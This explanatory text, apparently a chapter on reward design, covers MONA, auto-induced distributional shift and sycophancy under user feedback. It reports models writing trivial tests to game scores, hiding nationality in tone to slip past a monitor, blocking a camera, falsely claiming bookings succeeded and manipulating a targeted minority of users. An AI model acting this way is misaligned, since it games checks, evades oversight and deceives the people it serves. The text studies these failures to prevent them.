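Reactions from live users only supplement Composer's training. Jackson and colleagues write that developers train coding models mainly in simulated environments, where the model uses a computer to work on a task. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says these environments must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes detect a fake one. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026,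 was trained at a larger scale with more advanced environments and is meant for sustained work on long tasks.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that, on one set of coding tests, Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes per task and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 17.7 minutes. These times come from using the models rather than training them, and training episodes may differ in length.

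Training can still fit the bandit model when answers are long. Lambert reports that reasoning models can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more on a single problem, and if no tool or person intervenes, the whole answer is still one output. Agents that browse the web or run code are different because they see the results before deciding what to do next. Lambert suggests that discounting may become useful again for these agents.

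Coding agents already train on problems that the one-step view doesn't cover, though it still fits a model that answers a single prompt without tools. Public sources don't show how developers divide their training between the two. Jackson and colleagues expect episodes to keep getting longer. Users now typically react within an hour of an edit, but as agents take on longer background tasks, people may return only every few hours. Their feedback will then apply to a complete result, so it will better measure whether the work was useful, but it will be harder to tell which of the agent's many steps made it useful.

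## Scoring an output now for its long-run effects

Early signals work only if the company has complete histories of past outputs to learn from. Suppose the help desk cares whether its replies leave customers better able to protect their accounts over the next 40 years. At 1,000 enquiries a day, the first payoff would arrive after 14.6 million enquiries, but the whole run has only 100,000, and no past reply has a complete history. The company can wait for the eventual results or have an overseer score each reply now for its expected consequences.

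### Putting a forecast into the payoff

Many-step reinforcement learning still requires this choice. A many-step learner can credit earlier actions only with payoffs that arrive during training, and nobody can train on 40-year episodes. Distant effects can influence training only if someone predicts them and includes the prediction in the payoff.

The overseer then has to predict a reply's consequences and judge how good they would be. For example, one reply might tell the customer with the new phone how to switch off login codes, and she would rate it 0.95 today. An overseer who expects many such customers to lose their accounts within ten years as a result might score it 0.4.

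The overseer can still use evidence. For example, the tool can send the reply, and the overseer can read the customer's response before scoring the reply. Any observation that could serve as training data can also go to the overseer, who can use it to improve the forecast.

One reason to study the single-output case first is that everything that makes one output hard to score also makes a sequence hard to score, and sequences add problems of their own. Even with a single output, the overseer's judgements may be inconsistent, and scoring may take far more resources than running the tool, in which case the overseer might score only a random sample. The stakes may also vary enormously. If one enquiry in 1,000 matters 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the designer can make such enquiries about half of the training examples and divide their payoffs by 1,000. Both kinds of enquiry then contribute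 to the total payoff in the right proportions, and no single example dominates an update.

### Comparing two outputs

Long-run forecasts are noisy, and the noise can hide the difference between two similar replies. Suppose their true long-run payoffs are 0.62 and 0.60, and the overseer scores each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the better reply gets the higher score only 53 percent of the time.

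The overseer can instead compare the replies directly. Much of what makes the forecasts uncertain, such as whether the customer will still have an account in ten years, affects both replies equally and so cancels out. If the error of a direct comparison is 0.01, the overseer picks the better reply 98 percent of the time. The approach relies on the hope that the error shrinks as the replies become more alike.

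C(y, y′) measures how much better reply y is than reply y′, so C(y′, y) = −C(y, y′). Two copies of the tool each propose a reply. If the first proposes y and the second proposes y′, their payoffs are C(y, y′) and C(y′, y). At the equilibrium of this game, neither copy can gain by choosing differently, so the tool never sends a reply that is clearly worse than another it could have found. This works even if preferences are circular, as with the short, friendly and detailed replies. If those three preferences are equally strong, the tool sends each kind of reply a third of the time.

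Short-term evidence is harder to use when the overseer compares two replies. The customer receives only one of them, so the overseer has to compare her actual reaction with a guess about how she would have reacted to the other, which adds noise. A bandit learner has to explore for the same reason, because it sees only the payoff of the action it takes.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

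A tool trained on the overseer's forecasts can find good replies faster than the overseer could, but all it can learn about their distant effects is what the overseer believes. Suppose a reply that teaches customers to manage their own login codes is worth 0.9 over ten years, but the overseer expects 0.5. Exploration can't correct this mistake, because the overseer will score the reply 0.5 each time the tool tries it.

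Forecasts can also be too high, and training favours outputs whose forecasts are too high, just as the highest of 1,000 policy estimates from a log tends to be an overestimate. The tool doesn't need to intend to deceive the overseer for this to happen, since training reinforces whatever scores well. As a first defence, the overseer can inspect a reply before anybody receives it, but this doesn't help if the reply misleads the overseer too.

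The standard answer to both problems is to build stronger overseers. People can judge whether a short piece of reasoning is sound, so a system can get quick feedback on how well it reasons. A developer could train the system on short pieces and then let it reason for much longer, which might produce better forecasts than any person could make. An overseer should be harder to fool if it is more capable than the tool and can partly see how the tool reached its output.

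It is still unknown whether good short pieces combine into good long-run forecasts. The overseer may also lack the information it needs. For example, to judge whether a picture is original, the overseer has to know which other pictures influenced it. The overseer can check the record if the system looked those pictures up, but there may be no general way to extract the information if the system memorised them during training.

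### Confusing a payoff with a value

An overseer who scores a situation by its prospects is estimating its value V, the expected payoff from then on. A learner that adds up such scores over many steps counts the same future payoffs again at every step.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go wrong with a three-state example. In help desk terms, a customer with no problem earns the company 0 a day and has a 1 percent chance of a new problem each day. Diagnosing a problem costs 1 a day. Once the tool has a diagnosis, it can fix the problem the next day and earn 100, or go on diagnosing. After a fix, the customer has no problem again.

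| State | True payoff | Value compared with having no problem |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | −1 | 97.1 |
| Problem fixed | 100 | 99.0 |

A tool that fixes every problem promptly has an average payoff of 0.97 a day. Suppose the overseer scores diagnosis at 5 instead of −1, because it leads to a fix. That tool then averages a score of only 1.03 a day, because new problems are rare, while a tool that diagnoses the same problem forever scores 5 a day. A learner that maximises the long-run average score will therefore never fix anything, and its true payoff will be −1 a day, the worst possible.

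To define the mistake in general, Marklund and colleagues call a proxy payoff conflated if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V,$$

where r is the true payoff and β is a number above 0 and at most 1. They prove that in this example, however small β is, the learner gets stuck if the payoff for a fix is large enough and new problems are rare enough.

The values in the table do no harm if the learner looks only one step ahead. During diagnosis, it can move to a state worth 99.0 or stay in one worth 97.1, so it fixes the problem. Adding the values up causes trouble, because it gives 97.1 a day for staying and only 1.9 for fixing problems. Another option is to score only the change in prospects, which would be 0 for the fix and −1.97 for another day of diagnosis. Exact scores of this kind can be added up safely, but Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox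 and colleagues (2024) in which learners did poorly with approximate ones.

Payoffs learned from human comparisons can have the same problem. In the usual method, people see two short stretches of behaviour and are assumed to prefer the one with the higher total payoff, but they also consider where each stretch leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each stretch is a single step and people judge partly by the value of where it ends, the learned payoff equals the value plus a constant, even with unlimited data. They cite an agent trained on a learned payoff in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb past a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

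*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a remedy that scores each stretch by its payoffs plus the value of the state where it ends, and learns payoffs and values as two separate functions. The severe failure is proved only for the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect it wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI therapist earns its score whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, so it never goes on to cure the patient.

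### Optimising one step at a time

Forecasts are therefore safer to use with a learner that doesn't add them up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this combination into a training method in *MONA* (2025), which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They compare its aim to that of approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014.

1. The learner goes through a whole episode as usual.
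2. An overseer gives each output an **approval** score for how much it seems to help with the rest of the task. The score must not depend on how the episode actually turned out.
3. Training cuts the episode into single steps and adds the approval to each step's own payoff.
4. Each output becomes more or less likely according to its own total. Nothing that happens later in the episode affects it.

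With a for the approval score, the learner chooses its output at each step to maximise

$$f(x_h, y_h) + a(x_h, y_h).$$

The overseer's estimate replaces the expected later payoffs in ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner trains on each step as if it were a round of a contextual bandit, even though its outputs still affect the inputs it gets next.

The optimisation is the same as with a discount factor of zero, so later payoffs don't count. But a discount factor of zero on its own leaves only f to maximise, which is why the myopic learner never opened the combination lock. An overseer who knows how account recovery works could give an approval of 0.8 to reply 4, the correct first step, and a MONA learner would then send that reply.

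Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval always equals the value of what would follow under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy for the whole episode. If the approval equals the value of what would follow under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert, but only by improving on the expert's choice one step at a time.

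They also describe a version that looks M steps ahead. It counts only the payoffs within those M steps, whereas a discount factor between 0 and 1 gradually reduces the weight of later payoffs. Looking further ahead usually brings higher payoffs and more opportunities for exploits. In one of their small examples, however, a learner that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

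### A two-step exploit with payoffs

Suppose the help desk tool first writes the customer survey question and then the reply. The overseer scores the question, and customers score the reply by answering the question. A careful reply solves 70 percent of problems, while a stock reply solves 20 percent but arrives instantly.

| Survey question | Approval | Careful reply earns | Stock reply earns | Best total |
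|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did this solve your problem?" | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| "Did you get a quick answer?" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Training on the total payoff leads the tool to ask about speed and send the stock reply, because the total is then 1.4, compared with 1.3 for asking the better question. This is a multi-step exploit, since neither step would raise the total without the other. The overseer prefers the better question by only 0.2, and the worse question leads to a payoff 0.3 higher at the second step.

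Step-by-step training scores the first output on approval alone. The tool therefore asks whether the reply solved the problem, because that question gets an approval of 0.6 and the other gets 0.4, and then writes the careful reply. The overseer only has to rank the two questions correctly. To prevent the exploit under ordinary training, the overseer would have to know how much reward the worse question will lead to later and make the gap in approval larger than that.

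If the approval of the second question rises from 0.4 to 0.65, perhaps because the overseer believes that customers who get quick answers stay loyal, step-by-step training chooses it too, followed by the stock reply. The result is the same whether the overseer made an honest mistake or the tool found wording that made the question look better than it is.

### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to contain exploits. Both methods received the same scores for each step, so the comparison isolates the effect of passing payoffs back from later steps.

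In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the fraction of these tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The environment had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

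After about 500 training steps, ordinary training produced trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training got the higher measured payoff, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, which makes the set-up somewhat artificial.

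The second environment involved loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that didn't use nationality could earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

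The MONA model earned roughly that much. The ordinary model earned more and almost never triggered the monitor, because it conveyed nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's hardly changed.

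In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the results were much the same. The researchers think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The results from this environment are therefore good evidence for cutting the link between steps, but weak evidence that approval guided the model.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each step subtracts 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the agent earns at least 1.5 if it blocks the camera and less than 1 if it behaves as intended.

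*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the original team's released results for neural-network agents. After ordinary training, agents used the exploit in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. After MONA training, those rates were 0 and 99.9 percent. This confirms the published contrast, but from the same data rather than an independent rerun. In a further test by Farquhar and colleagues, MONA trained the exploit out of an agent that began by using it every time, so it does more than steer exploration away from exploits.

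The approval in this environment came from a policy that already did the task as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent failed more often. Looking a few steps ahead restored much of its performance without bringing back the exploit, but the exploit returned with longer horizons. Without any approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task, but it exploited the camera less than with very noisy approval.

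Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction environment in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried collusion but never settled on it, so there was no exploit for MONA to prevent.

### What MONA gives up

MONA should earn less measured payoff than ordinary training, since it doesn't maximise the total. In the loan environment, the gap could reach 0.6 per decision (1 minus 0.4), although the designers wanted none of that extra payoff. Where the measured payoff is trustworthy, MONA loses something the designers do want. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have given it low approval. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, since developers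 could still detect and correct most exploits.

MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the programming environment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the right answer to each test instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with the length penalty, and they recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why MONA wouldn't write trivial tests as well in the programming experiment, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also favoured thorough tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. In the survey example, rewarding correctness alone would mean giving both questions an approval of 0.6. Step-by-step training would then favour neither question, and the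 tool's choice would depend on how it behaved before training.

Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo made in 2020. An overseer who approves the first paragraph of a book is imagining how the rest will go. If the overseer would like the finished book because it contains persuasive propaganda, or because it will sell well, a paragraph that leads there gets high approval. That approval trains the learner towards a long-run plan, even though the learner receives no later payoff. Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that the first step of an exploit usually looks strange to people, and that training won't favour it unless it looks at least as good as the honest alternative. That makes exploits less likely, but it depends on what overseers tend to notice, and a more capable learner may find steps that don't look strange.

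### Where the approval comes from

An overseer can avoid some forecasting mistakes by watching what happens next. This works well for a single output, but doing it over several steps can bring the exploit back. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide, and used the payoff of its decision as the approval. The summaries again conveyed nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

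They describe a range of ways to produce approval. The safest is for the overseer to predict how useful an output would be if the overseer completed the task personally, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Predicting how useful the output would be to the learner allows more plans, and they expect this to be the right option in many cases. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the episode finish and bases approval on the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Letting the overseer see only the immediate effect of a step, such as the page that a click opens, would prevent many simple mistakes while revealing little about the eventual result.

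Hiring better forecasters can cause problems even if the forecasters never see the outcome. In the loan environment, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high payoff. The overseer would then approve the exploit without understanding it.

Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability of intended behaviour and of the exploit, and the approval was the difference between them. The best run had no exploits, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Most configurations ran only once, and training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to exploit it, so the absence of exploits may reflect too little training rather than a safe overseer.

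## Checking whether outputs change later inputs or the judge

The bandit model assumes that a reply affects neither later enquiries nor the standard by which customers judge it. Training one step at a time, as MONA does, removes the learner's reason to exploit any failure of these assumptions, but it doesn't make them true. A company can also restore that reason without noticing.

### An incentive that training hides

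Suppose half of the help desk's customers have easy problems and rate its replies 0.9, while the other half have hard problems and rate them 0.4. The average rating is 0.65. If the tool answered the hard enquiries curtly, those customers would rate its replies 0.3 and half of them would stop writing in. The average rating would then rise to (2 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.70, although nobody had received a better reply.

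A learner that compares replies to the same enquiry won't discover this, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. But suppose the company runs several versions of the tool, each with its own customers, and every month replaces the worst-rated version with a copy of the best. A version that happened to be curt would lose its difficult customers, get the highest rating and be copied.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term **auto-induced distributional shift** for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. In the paper's terms, an incentive to cause such a shift is **present** if the behaviour would raise measured performance, as being curt does here, from 0.65 to 0.70. The incentive is **revealed** if the training method would teach the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience,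 and **hidden** otherwise. Training on single enquiries hides the incentive to be curt, and monthly replacement reveals it. A learner **pursues** the incentive if it behaves that way. This might not happen even under monthly replacement, perhaps because no version is curt for long enough to drive anyone away.

A tool that has behaved well may therefore start behaving badly when the company changes how it selects versions, even if the payoffs stay the same.

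Some shifts are welcome. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that makes collisions rarer by warning drivers of them. A shift can also occur when a system isn't rewarded for causing it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarised sections of a book and then summarised its own summaries. Each round of training changed the summaries it would receive at the next level, so its inputs always differed from its training data. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, distinguishes auto-induced shift from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stops behaving as people intended after its inputs change through no action of its own.

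### Playing against one's own last move

Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a myopic learner could gain by changing its own next round. The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect, but the learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't see.

| Previous move | Payoff for defecting now | Payoff for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
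| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current payoff by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. But a learner that maximizes only the current payoff should defect, because defecting raises that payoff by 0.5 in both rows. Defecting is the intended behaviour in this test, despite its name. A learner that mostly cooperates fails because it is giving up current payoff to improve its next round.

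The learner was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. When the researchers trained it on current payoffs alone, it almost always passed. They then added an outer loop, **population-based training**, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, ranked by their payoff in the last round of the interval. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The payoffs stayed the same, and each learner still updated itself only on current payoffs. But with large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

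This can happen even when replacement follows every round. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5, because it is now playing against its own earlier defection. The outer loop replaces the original with the copy, which changes nothing, since both defect. From then on both defectors earn −0.5 and the three cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

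Krueger and colleagues identified two ways in which a supposedly myopic system can fail the test:

- **A longer view.** They replaced the population with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total payoff over several rounds. The learner again cooperated, but only if the total covered more than one round.
- **A misleading average.** Q-learning, which here just keeps an average payoff for each move, can fail without an outer loop. The learner chose the move with the higher average and explored at a rate of 10 percent. Once it defects repeatedly, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, which pulls down the average for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs the two averages stayed almost equal and the learner cooperated most of the time.

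The Q-learning failure occurred only when the learner started with one invented record of a defection that earned −0.5 and its first round followed cooperation. Without these, the learner always learned to defect.

The researchers also built a supervised version, in which the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0. The best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training passed this test too, but population-based training often failed it.

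The proposed remedy is **context swapping**, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, so cooperating gives a learner no advantage over its rivals, and the outer loop favours defecting. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in both tests and stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners with replacement after every round, where cooperation was still as high as 20 percent.

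### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts what the user will click on and chooses the article for the top position. Showing a user a type of article makes users of the same type more interested in it. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article. The network can therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable.

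The experiment had 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random seeds. The outer loop of population-based training selected for accuracy every ten rounds. In the trials that used it, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

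Because Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, some shift would happen with any recommender. The evidence for an incentive is that there was more shift with the outer loop (population-based training) than with ordinary training, but only among learners with accuracy above 60 percent. Among less accurate learners, there was less. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can find the incentive.

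Here, swapping made no clear difference to the shift under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the site start with the same users, but their audiences become different over time, so the best predictions for one copy become wrong for another. A help desk that rotates its versions among groups of customers would have the same problem once the groups differed.

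These experiments, which used tiny learners and invented audiences, show that selecting among learners can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides. They do not estimate how often this happens in commercial systems. Later work considers similar loops in language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) compares language models' influence on their users' opinions with the echo chambers that recommenders create. It argues that personalising the model only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

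### Two readings of the payoff function

A reply can leave later enquiries unchanged and still influence the person who scores it. In Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, Paul Christiano considers a learner that receives an input x and gives an output y. Only then does it learn the function f, which scores every possible output. By that time, y may have influenced the person who supplies f. The learner can choose its output in two ways:

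1. It predicts f and picks the output with the highest expected score under that prediction.
2. For each output, it predicts what f would be if it gave that output. It then picks the output that would score highest under the f that follows it.

Suppose reply A explains how to move login codes to a new phone. Reply B is vaguer, but it opens with praise that puts the customer in a generous mood, so she would score any reply higher.

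| Reply the customer received | Her score for A | Her score for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under the first rule the tool sends A, because A scores higher whichever mood it predicts. Under the second rule it sends B, because the score of B after sending B (0.90) is higher than the score of A after sending A (0.70).

Under the first rule, the learner is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best policy in its comparison class for any fixed sequence of inputs and functions f. Under the second, the guarantee holds for any fixed sequence of inputs and mappings from outputs to functions. Suppose the tool serves 100,000 customers like this one and the class contains two policies, "always A" and "always B".

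| What the tool sends | Regret, first guarantee | Regret, second guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 20,000 |
| Always B | 5,000 | 0 |

The first guarantee holds each customer's actual mood fixed. A customer who received B would have given A 0.95, so the tool loses 0.05 each time it sends B, and small regret in this sense rules out always sending B. The second guarantee takes into account that sending A would have left her in her ordinary mood. A tool that always sends A loses 0.20 each time, because B would have earned 0.90 instead of 0.70, so small regret in this second sense rules out always sending A.

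Christiano favours the first guarantee because it is usually easier to achieve and seems more useful for keeping AI systems under control. Under this guarantee, the tool in the example gets no credit for improving the customer's mood, or even her judgement, for instance by explaining why a slower fix is safer. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from rewarding a system for preserving them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

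The first rule does not always prevent the harmful result. Suppose the praise in B convinces the customer that B is better, so that after reading it she would score A at 0.50 and B at 0.90. A tool that expects to send B will predict these scores and send B, while a tool that expects to send A will predict the scores in the top row of the table and send A. Both predictions come true. The first rule gives the tool no incentive to change her judgement, but a tool that already expects the change will send B.

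The rule a learner follows depends on its feedback. Hedge, the method for full feedback, receives the scores of both replies. In the original example, it moves towards A after every round, whichever reply it sent. A bandit learner receives only the score of the reply it sent, 0.70 for A or 0.90 for B, so it learns to send B. EXP4's guarantee doesn't prevent this. It requires payoffs that don't depend on the learner's current choice, and the only such payoffs here are "0.70 for sending A" and "0.90 for sending B". With those payoffs, EXP4's guarantee becomes the second guarantee. A company that trains its tool on customers' own ratings therefore gets the second rule by default.

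### What happens when users supply the payoffs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations lasted only one or two steps. The model behaved well in almost all of them at first, but training produced harmful behaviour within a few rounds of updates. The ratings went wrong for different reasons in different settings:

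- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence and rewarded the model for giving it. The model exploited a bad standard that the users already had.
- In booking chats, the booking system returned an error that users couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, so users rated it on false information.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who did had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the chat more highly. The model learned to push them towards it, which changed the judge. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

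In the therapy-style chats, even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users from background details and behaved properly with everyone else. One would expect a contextual bandit learner to find such a policy, because it can choose a different output for each kind of input.

Suppose 98 percent of the help desk's customers rate an honest reply at 0.8 and a manipulative one at 0.1, while the other 2 percent rate the honest reply at 0.4 and the manipulative one at 0.9. The tool gets an average rating of 0.792 if it is honest with everyone, 0.116 if it manipulates everyone, and 0.802 if it manipulates only the 2 percent. That last average is just 0.01 higher than the average for being honest with everyone, so a company that watches only the average could easily miss the 2,000 customers whom the tool manipulates.

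The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. When they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings in the booking chats but began talking users out of booking. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy-style chats, even at 75 percent of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

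The experiments show that a short horizon does not prevent harm when the ratings are faulty. Training over up to ten steps did not increase the harm much, though Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Since the users were simulated, the experiments can't show how many real people would reward the harmful behaviour.

A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a payoff based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main payoff signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had written earlier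 that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

OpenAI's checks missed the problem in part because none of those required before release tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a randomised trial the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it could not reveal that those ratings were rewarding the wrong behaviour. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

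Experiments with people have since tested whether sycophantic replies change the judge. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of an AI model. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies therefore changed the judgement of the people rating them and made further conversations more likely. The experiment doesn't show that the change in judgement caused the better ratings, since people may just enjoy agreement.

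In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the AI model Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, so an immediate rating could differ sharply from a later one. The data are observational, so they can't establish why the ratings were higher.

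Other evidence suggests that human ratings are only part of the cause. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people chose between responses. In one, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two datasets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so it depends heavily on the source of the ratings.

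Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. If the help desk's tool starts flattering customers, the company should therefore check what it adds to the input as well as how it computes the payoff.

### Comparing later inputs across random groups

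The company can test whether replies change later enquiries by assigning customers at random to different versions of the tool and comparing what they write afterwards. A postal strike or a December rush affects all groups equally, so a difference beyond chance must come from the versions. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 customers, and 12 percent of one and 14 percent of the other write again within a week. The standard error of the difference is about 0.5 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

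Several details affect whether this comparison works:

- Each customer should stay with one version. If the company randomises single enquiries instead, the same person receives replies from several versions, and nobody can tell which reply changed the next message.
- The company should count the customers who stop writing. In the example of the curt tool, the remaining ratings rose only because dissatisfied customers had left.
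- One group should get a simple baseline, such as the old standard replies. Two versions that drive away difficult customers at the same rate will look identical to each other.
- Small groups need separate attention. If only 2 percent of customers are vulnerable to manipulation, each group of 10,000 contains 200 of them. For a rate near one half, the standard error of the difference is then 5 percentage points, so only large effects will be visible.

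Written messages can differ in ways that nobody thought to count. The company can train a classifier to predict which version a customer had been using from her next message. If the classifier does better than chance on customers it was not trained on, the versions are producing different inputs.

A change can still go unnoticed if the company checks only the inputs. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that has an accurate camera and starts on the left 70 percent of the time. Later it starts on the left 30 percent of the time, but its camera image is mirrored, so it still sees "left" 70 percent of the time. Similarly, the share of customers who write back "solved, thanks" may stay the same while more of them are mistaken. The company should compare some messages with an independent record, such as whether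 the customer managed to log in.

A difference in later inputs shows that the outputs caused a shift, but not whether training rewards the tool for causing it. To test that, the company can plant a known incentive in a simulation, as Krueger and colleagues did. For example, simulated customers could rate curt replies slightly lower but stop writing after receiving them. The company then runs its whole process, including the monthly choice among versions, and repeats it with the same random seeds but without that choice. If curt replies spread only in the first run, the monthly choice is leading the tool to act on the incentive.

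### Scoring replies before they take effect

To test whether a reply changes the judge, the company can ask customers in both random groups to score the same reference reply. In the example with replies A and B, customers who had received A would score A at 0.70, and those who had received B would score A at 0.95. Because both groups score the same reply, the difference of 0.25 measures how far the tool's own reply has shifted the customers' standard.

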